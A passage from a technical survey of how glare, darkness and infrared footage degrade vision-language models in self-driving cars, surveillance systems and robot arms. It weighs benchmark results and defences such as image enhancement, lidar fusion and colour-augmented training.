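The crash count can't be turned into a risk either, because that would require knowing how far the vehicles drove with FSD on and how much of that distance was in poor visibility. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The count of nine may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying every crash consistently. Reuters reported that NHTSA was looking at six more crashes for a possible link,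 according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

The investigation still appeared to be open in October 2026. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, though NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer a question about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking.

A more recent crash shows how hard it is to attribute an accident to lighting. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Flares and emergency lights marked the scene. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that a vision problem contributed. The crash should not be counted as a lighting failure without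 the car's data.

The crashes are evidence that a car relying on cameras can fail to detect in time that it has lost sight of the road. A VLM using the same cameras would face the same difficulty. The crashes are not evidence of how often VLMs fail in glare, because nobody outside Tesla can tell from these documents whether FSD uses a VLM.

### From a planning error to a crash

The collision rates in the RoboDriveVLM tests are the share of plans that would end in a collision. The car never drives its own path. The program compares each plan with the recording, then moves on to the next frame as if the human driver had stayed in control. The rates therefore shouldn't be read as crash rates, which would imply that a car making two plans a second crashes about every three minutes in good light, where the rate is 0.29%.

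For a planning error to become a crash, several other things have to go wrong:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(E)\,P(R\mid E)\,P(B\mid E,R)\,P(H\mid E,R,B)$$

$E$ means that a plan would drive the car into something, $R$ that later plans repeat the mistake, $B$ that emergency braking doesn't prevent the collision, and $H$ that the driver doesn't take over in time. This leaves out evasive action by other people, which would lower the risk further. RoboDriveVLM measures the effect of lighting on only the first factor, which almost doubled for the DriveVLM rebuild in the hardest dark setting. If the same darkness also raised the second factor from 1% to 10%, and the other two stayed the same, the risk of a crash would rise nearly nineteenfold.

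Replanning could remove much of the measured harm. One second into the plan, the DriveVLM rebuild's collision rate was 0.07% both with the original pictures and in the hardest dark setting. Nearly all of the increase came at two and three seconds, and a car that replans every half second never follows one plan for that long. If a shadow or a passing headlight caused the mistake, the next plan may well be correct.

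Glare from low sun can affect many plans in a row. Suppose a model misses a parked car in 10% of its plans and has five chances to notice it. If the misses are independent, it misses the car all five times in one case out of 100,000. If the same glare causes them all, that could happen in nearly 10% of cases. Repeated errors can also add up, because a car that follows a slightly wrong path ends up somewhere the recorded driver never went. Tests on recordings can't capture this, so they may understate the danger of persistent bad light even though they overstate the danger of a brief error.

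A correct plan can come too late if glare delays detection of an obstacle. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. If glare hides a stationary vehicle until it is 40 metres away, the car will hit it at about 66 km/h. Emergency braking helps most when it uses a sensor that glare doesn't affect. In a car with only cameras, the same glare may prevent both the planner and the emergency braking system from detecting the vehicle in time.

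A driver needs more warning than the car does. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds increases the stopping distance at that speed to about 109 metres, so the alert would have to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car reached the obstacle. An alert immediately before impact, as in some of the FSD crashes, is almost useless. NHTSA also asked Tesla about a 2024 update that changed the colour of one such warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes seem to make the warning easier to miss.

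In its letter, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognize poor visibility, how soon it alerts the driver, and whether it brakes before it hands over control. NHTSA also asks for the distance driven each month in each mode. Together with the crash data, these answers could show how often the later safeguards work, at least for FSD. A similar estimate for a VLM that plans the path would require a simulator in which the car follows the VLM's plans under glare and darkness while other road users react to it.

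## Consequences for surveillance

A surveillance system usually passes its output to a person, who has time to look at the video and dismiss a false report, whereas in a car an error caused by lighting can lead to a crash within seconds. Human review doesn't help when the system misses something, because an operator who gets no alert has no reason to look at the video.

### What VLMs do with footage

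VLMs are commonly used to search recorded video by text. NVIDIA's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video* (2026) describes the method. A VLM writes descriptions of the video, and software stores them in a database along with embeddings. An operator can then type a request such as "white van at the gate" and get the closest matches. If the VLM fails to detect someone in a dark scene, the stored description omits that person, and later searches that rely on it will probably miss them too.

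VLMs can also monitor live video. AxxonSoft's *Vision-Language Model (VLM)* advertises a detector that compares the picture with an operator's written description. Professional Security's *Fisheye cameras* reports on i-PRO cameras, on sale from June 2026, that run generative AI onboard and raise an alert when the scene matches a description such as "person lying down". NVIDIA offers VLMs that check alerts from other software.

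A third use is writing reports. Milestone Systems (2026), a Danish maker of video software, announced a tool that uses VLMs to describe incidents in text. The company had trained these VLMs further on video for particular uses, starting with traffic.

Public bodies have also started to use VLMs. Seoul is testing one on 90 video channels in Yeongdeungpo district and wants to extend it to every district by 2030 (조, *서울시, CCTV 관제시스템 고도화..."시민 안전 지킨다*). The city's older AI has mistaken two people walking with their arms around each other for a fight, and someone lying on outdoor exercise equipment for a person who had collapsed. Officials hope a VLM will understand such scenes better. Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces* describes two cities that use cameras and VLMs to find abandoned cars and breaches of local codes. In Russia, the ЦРТ group launched a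 VLM for city monitoring in April. The company, which sells the product, says it can save over 90% of operators' time (CNews, *Группа ЦРТ представила визуально-языковую модель*, 2026).

### Pixels per metre

SynDORBench, which Yee and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether models can find a person at different distances and times of day. It has 54,864 questions about computer-generated pictures of one person in a desert, in an open field or on a ship wharf. The light matches morning, noon, evening or midnight. Some questions ask whether a person is visible, and others ask what the person is doing.

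The distances come from a standard for surveillance cameras, BS EN 62676-4. It specifies how many pixels should cover each metre of the scene for a human viewer to do four tasks. The minimum is 25 pixels per metre to detect a person, 62.5 to observe some details, 125 to recognize someone familiar and 250 to identify a stranger. Yee and colleagues chose the midpoints between these levels and calculated the matching distances:

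$$\text{pixels per metre} = \frac{h_{\text{image}}\, f}{D\, h_{\text{sensor}}}$$

Here $h_{\text{image}}$ is the image height in pixels (1,080), $f$ is the lens's focal length (2.8 mm), $D$ is the distance and $h_{\text{sensor}}$ is the sensor height (about 3 mm). At 10.8 metres, the picture covers about 11.5 metres from top to bottom, which gives 93.8 pixels per metre. The other two distances are 5.4 metres (187.5 pixels per metre) and 23 metres (43.8 pixels per metre). A person 1.7 metres tall is about 319 pixels high at the shortest distance and 74 at the longest.

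The standard is a guide to what people can see, but a VLM may receive less detail. If a model shrinks the 1,920-pixel-wide frame to 384 pixels, the person at 23 metres is only 15 pixels tall, about the size of one patch. Many VLMs cut large images into tiles to avoid this. The pixel count also doesn't account for lighting. The person covers as many pixels at midnight as at noon, but at midnight those pixels may hardly differ from the background.

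### Finding a person at night

Yee and colleagues tested 17 VLMs with up to about 8 billion parameters, and YOLO11x, a standard object detector. The table gives averages over the three distances for some of these models.

| Model | Day accuracy (%) | Night accuracy (%) | Night F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5 | 78.8 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 99.5 | 77.0 | 0.69 |
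| InternVL3-1B | 98.3 | 75.0 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8 | 68.4 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 0.52 |
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.3 | 39.8 | 0.37 |

Every daytime picture seems to count as showing a visible person, so daytime accuracy is the share of people the model found. For night pictures, the correct answer is "no" if a human viewer couldn't make the person out. People judged 2,000 pictures, and software trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

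F1 combines precision $P$, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of visible people that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The published scores for YOLO11x at 23 metres at night fit the following counts per 1,000 pictures. A human viewer could see the person in 669 pictures, and the detector found the person in 139 of those. It correctly reported nobody in the other 331. (The split between 669 and 331 comes from a small model that answered "no" every time, so its accuracy equals the share of pictures where "no" is correct.) These counts give the detector a precision of 100%, a recall of 21% and an F1 of 0.34. The published figure of 0.45 is the average of that F1 and the F1 for "no" answers, which was 0.56.

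By the same calculation, Gemma-3n-E4B found about 490 of the 669 visible people, or 73%, with very few false reports. In daylight at the same distance, Gemma-3n-E4B found 99% and YOLO11x found 53%.

Yee and colleagues describe the VLMs as effectively unusable at night when judged against a fixed performance threshold, but also report that they beat the standard detector, YOLO11x. Twelve of the 17 VLMs had a higher average night accuracy than YOLO11x. At 23 metres, replacing YOLO11x with Gemma-3n-E4B would more than triple the number of people found, but the system would still miss over a quarter of those a human viewer could see. YOLO11x might also find more people if it reported them at lower confidence, at the risk of more false alarms.

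An F1 threshold of 0.8 is hard to interpret because the score depends on the mix of pictures as well as the model's accuracy. No model's average F1 at night reached 0.8, although Gemma-3n-E4B scored 0.81 at 23 metres. It scored only 0.59 at 5.4 metres, where finding people should be easier. One reason is that "no" is the correct answer for only about 7% of the night pictures at that distance, so even a modest number of missed people sharply lowers the F1 for "no". A model that answered 80% of the "yes" pictures and 80% of the "no" pictures correctly would score 0.62 at 5.4 metres and 0.78 at 23 metres.

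The labels also limit the score. Yee and colleagues' labelling software had an F1 of 0.84 when compared with people's judgements. F1 is the same whichever set of answers counts as correct, so a model that agreed perfectly with people would also score only about 0.84. A score of 0.7 is therefore closer to human performance than it seems. The drop in the share of people found, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that darkness harms performance.

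Accuracy can mislead too. Gemma-3-4B had the highest night accuracy, but its low F1 suggests that it said "yes" to nearly everything. Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of about 81%, enough to pass the 80% that Yee and colleagues treat as the minimum for practical use. (Gemma-3-4B's accuracy and F1 at 23 metres also don't fit the picture counts implied by the other results, so one of them may be wrong.)

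Several small models did better than larger ones. InternVL3-1B, for example, beat both InternVL3-8B and GPT-4o-mini at night. But size may still matter, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did far better than the 3-billion one. None of the tested models is among the strongest of 2026.

### Tests on real footage

Real surveillance video adds crowds, odd camera angles and events that are hard to define. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on two sets of such footage, ShanghaiTech and CHAD. The researchers cut the video into clips of one to three seconds and asked it whether each clip showed abnormal human behaviour. The model had no extra training for the task.

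The model flagged only 1.9% of the abnormal one-second ShanghaiTech clips when given a short prompt written by a person, though every clip it flagged was abnormal. When the prompt also listed the events to look for, such as fighting and theft, recall rose to 26% and precision fell to 80%. The best combination of prompt and clip length reached 53% recall and 81% precision, for an F1 of 0.64. On CHAD, which has sharper video, the best F1 was 0.48, with 34% recall and 90% precision.

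Yao and colleagues did not separate the clips by lighting, so their results can't show how much darkness contributed to the misses. Darkness probably wasn't the main cause, since a list of events in the prompt raised recall from 2% to 26% on the same pictures. Anyone comparing day and night footage would need to keep the prompt the same, because a change in prompt could easily hide the effect of light.

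The model's precision of 81% would also be much lower in ordinary use, where nearly all clips are normal. If half of the test clips were abnormal, the model's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 12% of the normal ones. A camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so at that rate each camera would raise about 3,500 false alarms.

*SurveillanceVQA-589K* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader set of skills, using 589,380 questions about 159 hours of surveillance video. The questions covered what happened, where, in what order and why. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 5. The best of the eight VLMs, LLaVA-Video-7B, averaged 3.02. All eight averaged below 2 on questions about the cause of an abnormal event. On the same types of question, the models usually scored lower on abnormal clips than on normal ones.

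SurveillanceVQA-589K includes footage from day and night, but its main results don't separate the two. Its ranking of models is also doubtful because LLaVA-Video-7B helped write the descriptions that another model used to produce the questions and answers. If LLaVA-Video-7B misread a detail in a dark clip that the human annotator hadn't mentioned, its mistake could have become the official answer.

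Other models make the opposite error more often. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four small VLMs on videos of fights and crimes in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*. On the fight videos, the models were 82 to 86% accurate but reported a fight in 8.5 to 24.5% of the normal footage. On the crime videos, adding example pictures to the prompt raised Gemma-3's false-positive rate from 22% to 69% but lowered VideoLLaMA-3's from 20% to 5%. Benschop and colleagues conclude that such models aren't reliable enough to work alone.

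Results can look much better when the model judges a whole video. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 94% precision and 87% recall on crime videos. The model classified each video as normal or abnormal after seeing up to 32 frames from the entire recording. A live system has to raise alerts before an event ends, so results on the shorter clips are a better guide to how well it would do so. Neither study reports separate results for dark footage.

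### Infrared footage

Many surveillance cameras stop recording colour at night. By day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks infrared light, which people can't see. After dark, the camera moves the filter aside and lights the scene with its own infrared lamps. The resulting grey picture shows how strongly each surface reflects infrared, which can be very different from how bright it looks to the eye. Leaves and some black fabrics, for example, appear pale.

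Brightening an infrared picture cannot recover a jacket's colour. A search for "man in a red jacket" should ideally return no match or a note that the colour isn't visible, but a VLM might return a guess. A VLM could also correctly describe a jacket as "light" in the infrared picture even though the person an officer is looking for is wearing a dark one.

The lamps are usually next to the lens, so nearby surfaces are very bright and distant ones fade quickly. A person at 23 metres receives about 1/18 of the light that reaches someone at 5.4 metres, a difference of roughly 4 EV. Light from the front also removes many of the shadows that show the shape of a face or body. Raindrops and insects close to the lens can appear as large white spots, and reflective number plates may clip to white.

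Thermal cameras differ even more from ordinary ones. They record the heat that objects give off, so a warm person can stand out in complete darkness. But printed signs and the patterns on clothes mostly disappear, and ordinary glass blocks the view.

VLMs have probably seen many black-and-white photographs in training, which may help them recognize shapes in infrared footage but wouldn't teach them that black cloth can look pale in infrared. SynDORBench doesn't test this, because its "night-vision" pictures are ordinary night renderings that software has brightened. The studies of real footage don't give separate infrared scores in their main results, so a buyer can't use any of these scores to predict how a VLM will perform on a camera that switches to infrared at dusk.

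### Missed events and false alarms

How readily a system should raise an alert depends on what each error costs. If $p$ is the probability that the event is real, $C_M$ the cost of missing it and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

A system that only asks an operator to look at a screen should tolerate many more false alarms than one that sends police directly to someone who may be innocent. Suppose, using invented ratios, that missing someone who has collapsed is 50 times as bad as making an operator look at a screen for a few seconds. The system should then raise an alert whenever the probability of a collapse is above about 2%. If the alert instead sends police, a missed incident and a false alarm could be about equally bad, and the threshold would be about 50%.

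The benefit of a correct alert can be large. *서울시, ‘상황읽는 생성형 AI’ CCTV 도입* (박, 2026) reports that in December 2025, one of Seoul's older AI cameras detected a person who had collapsed on a ventilation grate, an operator called the police, and the person got home safely. 경향신문's *치매 어르신 실종 2시간 만에 발견”…AI 실종자 고속검색 시스템 성과* reports that operators used an AI search based on appearance and clothing to find a missing person with dementia about two hours after the call. Neither report says that the system used a VLM, but a VLM that misses people at night would put the same kinds of rescue at risk.

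False alarms can do harm even if nobody leaves the control room, because an operator who gets too many may start dismissing alerts without looking closely and miss real events. Seoul's AI cameras produced 4.54 million false alarms a month before the city retrained the software, and 350,000 afterwards. Each operator is responsible for about 1,200 cameras on average (경향신문's *서울시, 상황·맥락 읽는 AI로 CCTV 고도화한다*). With 120,000 cameras, this implies about 100 operators, each getting about 3,500 false alarms a month even after the retraining. The city hasn't said that lighting caused these errors, and its published examples concern people's postures.

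A threshold that works well by day can work poorly in the dark. In SynDORBench, most models' errors at night were failures to report people, much like the missed objects in DarkQA. A system with this weakness would raise fewer alerts after dark, and operators could easily mistake that for a quiet night. Other losses of detail can have the opposite effect. When Benschop and colleagues blurred people's faces for privacy, the rate of false fight reports rose by between 2 and 10.5 percentage points across all four models. It is therefore risky to assume that bad light always makes a VLM report less.

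Operators are also less able to check alerts at night. Human viewers presumably couldn't make out the person in about a third of SynDORBench's night pictures at 23 metres. An operator who gets an alert about such a picture can't confirm or reject the alert from the video, and must either ignore it or send someone.

Searches and written reports can harm innocent people more directly. One model in DarkQA called most objects black in near darkness. If a VLM made the same mistake on street footage, a search for a suspect in a black coat could return people in coats of any colour, and a report would state the wrong colour as fact. Police could then stop someone because of this error. Keeping the original video with every description would let an investigator check the description before acting on it.

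Missed events are harder to measure because they don't appear in the alert log. A control room could estimate the miss rate by having staff walk, fall or lie down in front of its cameras, by day and by night, and counting how many of these staged events the system misses.

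## Ways to make models more robust to lighting

If a VLM misses people after dark, control room operators can brighten the video before the model sees it, add another kind of sensor, change how the model uses the image, retrain the model, or pass difficult cases to a person. Brightening is the easiest to try because it doesn't require changing the model.

### Brightening the image first

Low-light enhancement software brightens and cleans a dark image. *DarkQA* tested four such programs (DarkIR, RetinexFormer, ZeroDCE and RUAS) on its noisy pictures of rooms. Accuracy rose at 7.5 and 9 EV but fell at 2, 4 and 6 EV, and it never returned to the well-lit level. The effect also depended on the program.

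The researchers suspect that enhancers suit some levels of darkness better than others. The VLMs' tolerance for mild darkness may also matter. In VLM-RobustBench, strong darkening without added noise lowered models' scores by only 1.6 points on average, so brightening mildly dark images could help only a little, while any detail the enhancer smears or invents still does harm. At 9 EV the models are already near chance, so their scores can't fall much further.

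Enhancement worked better in SynDORBench, the simulated surveillance test, where Yee and colleagues imitated a night-vision camera in software. Their program converts the stored pixel values to linear light, raises the overall brightness, evens out the colours, removes noise, strengthens local contrast, and compresses the result back into an ordinary image. The table gives averages over the three distances.

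| Model | Accuracy (%): night → processed | F1: night → processed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 77.0 → 85.8 | 0.69 → 0.78 |
| InternVL3-1B | 75.0 → 84.1 | 0.67 → 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.3 → 76.4 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.8 → 64.4 | 0.37 → 0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 86.3 → 86.9 | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| YOLO11x (detector) | 54.7 → 56.9 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7 → 74.7 | 0.71 → 0.67 |

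Enhancement made 16 of the 17 VLMs more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse at all three distances, although the smaller model in the same family improved a lot. Operators would therefore have to test enhancement on the exact model they use.

Gemma-3n-E2B's scores at 23 metres imply that it found about 69% of the visible people before processing and 85% after, if the processed and unprocessed pictures have the same mix of visible and invisible people. By day it found 99% at that distance, so processing made up roughly half of the difference.

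Two differences between the benchmarks could explain the different results. DarkQA adds heavy sensor noise, which brightening amplifies, while SynDORBench's computer-generated night scenes may contain much less. DarkQA also asks about colours and room types, while these SynDORBench scores cover only whether a person is visible, which a model can tell from an outline.

Some conventional vision systems also benefit. *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes an enhancer that helped existing programs outline objects in street scenes at night, find faces in dark crowds and detect objects in Loh and Chan's low-light photographs. It attributes part of the benefit to leaving already bright areas unchanged. Those programs look for specific shapes, so their results are weak evidence of how a VLM would answer questions about the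 same scenes.

### Why a better-looking image may not help

Enhancement can't add information about the scene. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $X$ the dark image and $g(X)$ the enhanced one, then

$$I(Y;\,g(X)) \le I(Y;\,X)$$

where $I$ measures how much the image reveals about the answer. An enhancer knows what rooms usually look like and can paint in a plausible cushion, but it has no evidence about this particular sofa beyond the dark pixels.

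Brightening a dark image should help the encoder use the information that remains. Encoders respond weakly to faint contrasts in dark images, and brightening moves those contrasts into the normal range. For example, darkening by 9 EV leaves stored values from 0 to 15, and multiplying them by 17 restores the original brightness. However, the restored picture still has only 16 levels in each colour channel, and a noise error of one step becomes an error of 17.

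Developers also usually design enhancers to produce pictures that look clean to people or match a well-lit photograph, rather than to help a VLM interpret them. Smoothing away grain makes a picture look better, but it can erase the weave that distinguishes a blanket from a coat. The smoothed surfaces may also be unlike anything in the VLM's training images.

In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) found this mismatch with other kinds of damage. They added noise, blur, snow or fog to pictures and then cleaned them with restoration software. On a test of reading text in photographs, noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 77.9 to 65.5, and restoration raised it only to 69.3. On a test of mathematical diagrams and charts, noise lowered the score from 61.6 to 57.5, and restoration lowered it further, to 50.2. Software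 trained to clean photographs may well damage the thin lines and small labels in diagrams.

Some of these restoration results look faulty. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly zero on a set of multiple-choice science questions with images, though random guessing would normally score above zero. On another test, LLaVA-1.5 had the same score, 31.0, after restoration for each of the five kinds of damage. The text-reading scores are probably the most reliable, because they vary plausibly with the damage.

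Xing and colleagues propose tuning the image for the model instead of for people. They put a small adjustable filter in front of the encoder and adapt the encoder's first layers, changing less than 1% of the model's parameters. They report robustness gains of up to 8.6%. They didn't test the method in darkness, where missing information may be a bigger problem than unsuitable style.

### Adding a lidar

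Another sensor can supply information that the camera didn't record. Lidar provides its own light, so it works at night, but most VLMs accept only ordinary images. *DepthVision* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2025) therefore converts lidar readings into images that look like daytime photographs.

One method that doesn't require retraining the VLM projects lidar points onto the camera's view and fills the gaps between them with the nearest measured distance. An image generator trained on paired daytime photographs and lidar scans then produces a colour image from the distances, and a small network cleans up the result in three passes.

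The system mixes the real and generated pictures according to the average brightness $L$ of the camera image, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$I_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, I_{\text{camera}} + (1-\alpha)\, I_{\text{lidar}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{L - 0.15}{0.35 - 0.15}$$

Below a brightness of 0.15, the method uses only the generated picture, and above 0.35 it uses only the camera image. At 0.25, each contributes half. A second version applies the same rule to each pixel separately.

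Kirchner and colleagues tested both versions with 400 questions about real street scenes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The questions about safety-critical objects ask how many nearby vehicles or other objects pose a collision risk.

| Model and input | All questions, day | All questions, night | Safety-critical objects, night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, camera only | 78.8 | 72.1 | 53.3 |
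| Whole-image mixing | 78.8 | 74.8 | 66.7 |
| Pixel-by-pixel mixing | 62.7 | 70.2 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, camera only | 77.1 | 64.6 | 57.8 |
| Whole-image mixing | 77.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| Pixel-by-pixel mixing | 74.4 | 67.0 | 60.0 |

Whole-image mixing made no difference by day because the system switched it off. At night it helped most with the safety-critical questions, where the outline of an unlit car matters more than its colour, with gains of 13 and 15 points. But all six night scores on those questions are consistent with a set of only 45 questions, so the gains would amount to six and seven extra correct answers. Accuracy at naming objects fell slightly at night, by 1.6 points for Qwen2-VL and 3.9 for LLaVA.

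Pixel-by-pixel mixing lowered Qwen2-VL's daytime accuracy at naming objects from 94.7% to 63.2%. A likely reason is that it treats dark pixels as badly lit, even when they belong to a black car in full sun, and replaces them with generated texture.

The colours in the generated picture are guesses, since the software works from distances alone. A VLM that relied on this picture could see the shape of a traffic light but would have no real evidence of which lamp was lit. The brightness rule also fails to detect glare, because strong sunlight raises the picture's average brightness. The system would therefore keep using the camera when it most needed the lidar.

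DepthVision's main drawback is that it needs lidar, so a car with only cameras would need new hardware. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that lidar adds complexity and expense but don't give a price. The generator also needs a computer in the vehicle, and theirs had a high-end graphics card that may have been more than the task required. Extra sensors don't guarantee robustness either. RoboDriveVLM's collision rate still tripled in the hardest dark setting, even with undamaged lidar data.

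### Re-weighting the image while answering

Sometimes the image still contains the evidence, but the model uses it poorly. Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) tries to correct this without retraining. A model's attention weights determine how much each image patch contributes to its next step. VEA reads these weights in a few layers chosen for each model, treats the patches with high weights as the likely evidence, and emphasizes them before the model answers.

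Mammen and colleagues applied VEA to the driving questions from their glare tests. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini.

| Model | Clean images | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.18 | +5.37 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +7.97 | +3.22 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.25 | +0.72 |
| Gemma4-E4B | −0.81 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −4.03 | −2.42 |

With VEA, Qwen3.5-9B answered about 60 more of the 1,117 questions correctly under glare, recovering around 43% of the accuracy it had lost to glare. It is the only model for which VEA seems to help with glare in particular. VEA improved Alpamayo's answers in general, but more on clean images than under glare, which widened the gap between the two conditions. LLaVA-OneVision lost accuracy in both.

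The benefit to Qwen3.5-9B doesn't extend to every task. Under glare, it gained 0.7 points on the French theory questions but lost 10 on the spatial-reasoning set, though 10 points there is only five questions. VEA depends on the model's attention being in roughly the right place. If glare has turned a car completely white, there is nothing to emphasize. If the glare draws the model's attention, VEA could make the error worse.

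With VEA, Alpamayo answered more theory questions correctly, but its confidence became less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. VEA usually added less than a second per question, and at most about three seconds, for one model and dataset; a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres each second.

### Training with varied light

A more direct approach is to expose the model to more varied lighting during training. Lighting augmentation does this by randomly changing the brightness, contrast or colour of each training picture while keeping the correct answer the same. The original CLIP training didn't include this step.

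Adversarial training replaces the random change with the most damaging one:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $T(x;\phi)$ is picture $x$ under lighting $\phi$, $\Phi$ is the set of allowed lightings, $f_w$ is the model with parameters $w$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error against the correct answer $y$. The inner step searches for the lighting that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. The worst lighting changes as the model changes, so the search has to start again.

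The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA) needs about 40 minutes per photograph on one graphics card, so a single pass through 10,000 photographs would take about nine months. Simple brightness and colour changes are much faster, but they don't reproduce a shadow across a face or a lamp in the corner of a room.

Liu and colleagues, who presented ITA, and Zhao and colleagues, who studied projected triangles, both call for better robustness to lighting, but neither team tested a defence. The most informative test of one was on robot-control models, called vision-language-action models. These usually add a network for movement to a VLM, so they can have similar problems with light.

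### Robots that learned to ignore colour

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, present FLARE, a search for the spotlight that most disrupts a robot arm. The spotlight stays above one point on the work surface, while the search varies its height, beam width and intensity, and the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour. The search tries 300 settings and favours those that make the arm fail and stray furthest from its normal path. It needs no access to the model's internal workings.

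The main tests used SmolVLA, a small robot model built on the VLM SmolVLM2-500M, in three sets of simulated tasks. The researchers trained one version on the original pictures and another with strong colour augmentation, which shifted the hue by any amount and varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table gives the percentage of the 500 attempts in each condition that succeeded.

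| Tasks | Original: normal → random spotlight → searched spotlight | Augmented: same conditions | Original: grey images | Augmented: grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2 → 15.4 → 0.0 | 79.4 → 77.4 → 78.8 | 0.0 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4 → 7.8 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 91.6 → 93.2 | 10.0 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4 → 22.4 → 0.0 | 50.2 → 49.2 → 47.2 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

The searched spotlight made the original SmolVLA fail completely, and in the worst case its arm strayed 115.5 cm from its normal path. OpenVLA, a larger model, still had a success rate of 1.6% to 11.2%. SmolVLA was fragile even without an attacker, since a random spotlight removed most of its success.

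The augmented model did as well on grey images as on colour ones, which suggests that augmentation solved the lighting problem by making the model ignore colour. This did not hurt its performance because these tasks rarely require telling apart two objects that differ only in colour. The original model relied too heavily on colour and failed almost completely on grey images, even though shapes alone should have been enough for most tasks.

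Watanabe and colleagues then ran tests on a real robot arm, using a programmable coloured lamp. In one task, the arm had to put a red ball in a bin. In the other, it had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, as instructed. They also tested ChromaGuard, their own form of augmentation, which varies the same properties except hue. The figures are success rates in per cent, from 40 attempts at the first task and 80 at the second.

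| Model and training | One ball: normal → spotlight | Red or blue: normal → spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original | 67.5 → 0.0 | 78.8 → 21.3 |
| SmolVLA, full colour augmentation | 77.5 → 67.5 | 48.8 → 37.5 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0 → 67.5 | 95.0 → 88.8 |
| π0.5, original | 77.5 → 25.0 | 47.5 → 18.8 |
| π0.5, full colour augmentation | 77.5 → 77.5 | 40.0 → 47.5 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0 → 77.5 | 51.3 → 55.0 |

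With full colour augmentation, SmolVLA chose between the balls no better than chance. In normal light it succeeded 39 times out of 80, and in 37 of its 41 failures it picked up the wrong ball. The original version made that mistake only twice, and the ChromaGuard version never made it in normal light. The ChromaGuard version also did better than full augmentation at distinguishing red from pink (82.5% against 50%).

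The evidence for ChromaGuard comes almost entirely from SmolVLA. π0.5, another robot model, chose the wrong colour about half the time no matter how the researchers trained it. They suspect that its earlier training caused this. ChromaGuard did protect π0.5 from the spotlight in the one-ball task, but so did full augmentation.

The researchers describe ChromaGuard as adversarial training, but they replaced the inner search with random changes because searching would have taken too much computation. The results therefore show that well-chosen augmentation helps, but not whether true adversarial training would do better. The researchers also say that full augmentation turns the model's visual encoder into something like a greyscale processor. But they kept the encoder fixed in SmolVLA, so the later parts of the model must have learned to disregard the colour information they received.

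### What a model loses by ignoring light

Shifting the hue of training images makes them contradict instructions that name a colour. If a robot is told to pick up the red ball, a 120-degree shift turns that ball green and a blue ball red, but picking up the green ball is still labelled as correct. After enough such examples, the model's best strategy is to ignore colour.

Complete invariance to light would be a problem even with perfectly realistic relighting. The light that reaches the camera from a surface in colour channel $c$ is roughly

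$$I_c = R_c\, L_c$$

where $R_c$ is the share of light the surface reflects and $L_c$ is the light falling on it. A red ball that reflects 80% of red light and 20% of green and blue looks the same under a white lamp as a white ball that reflects 80% of everything under a suitably red lamp. If a model had to give the same output for a ball under every possible lamp, judging only from the ball's own pixels, it would have to give the same output for both balls.

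The surroundings can help. When one lamp lights both the ball and the table, the lamp cancels out of the comparison:

$$\frac{I_c(\text{ball})}{I_c(\text{table})} = \frac{R_c(\text{ball})}{R_c(\text{table})}$$

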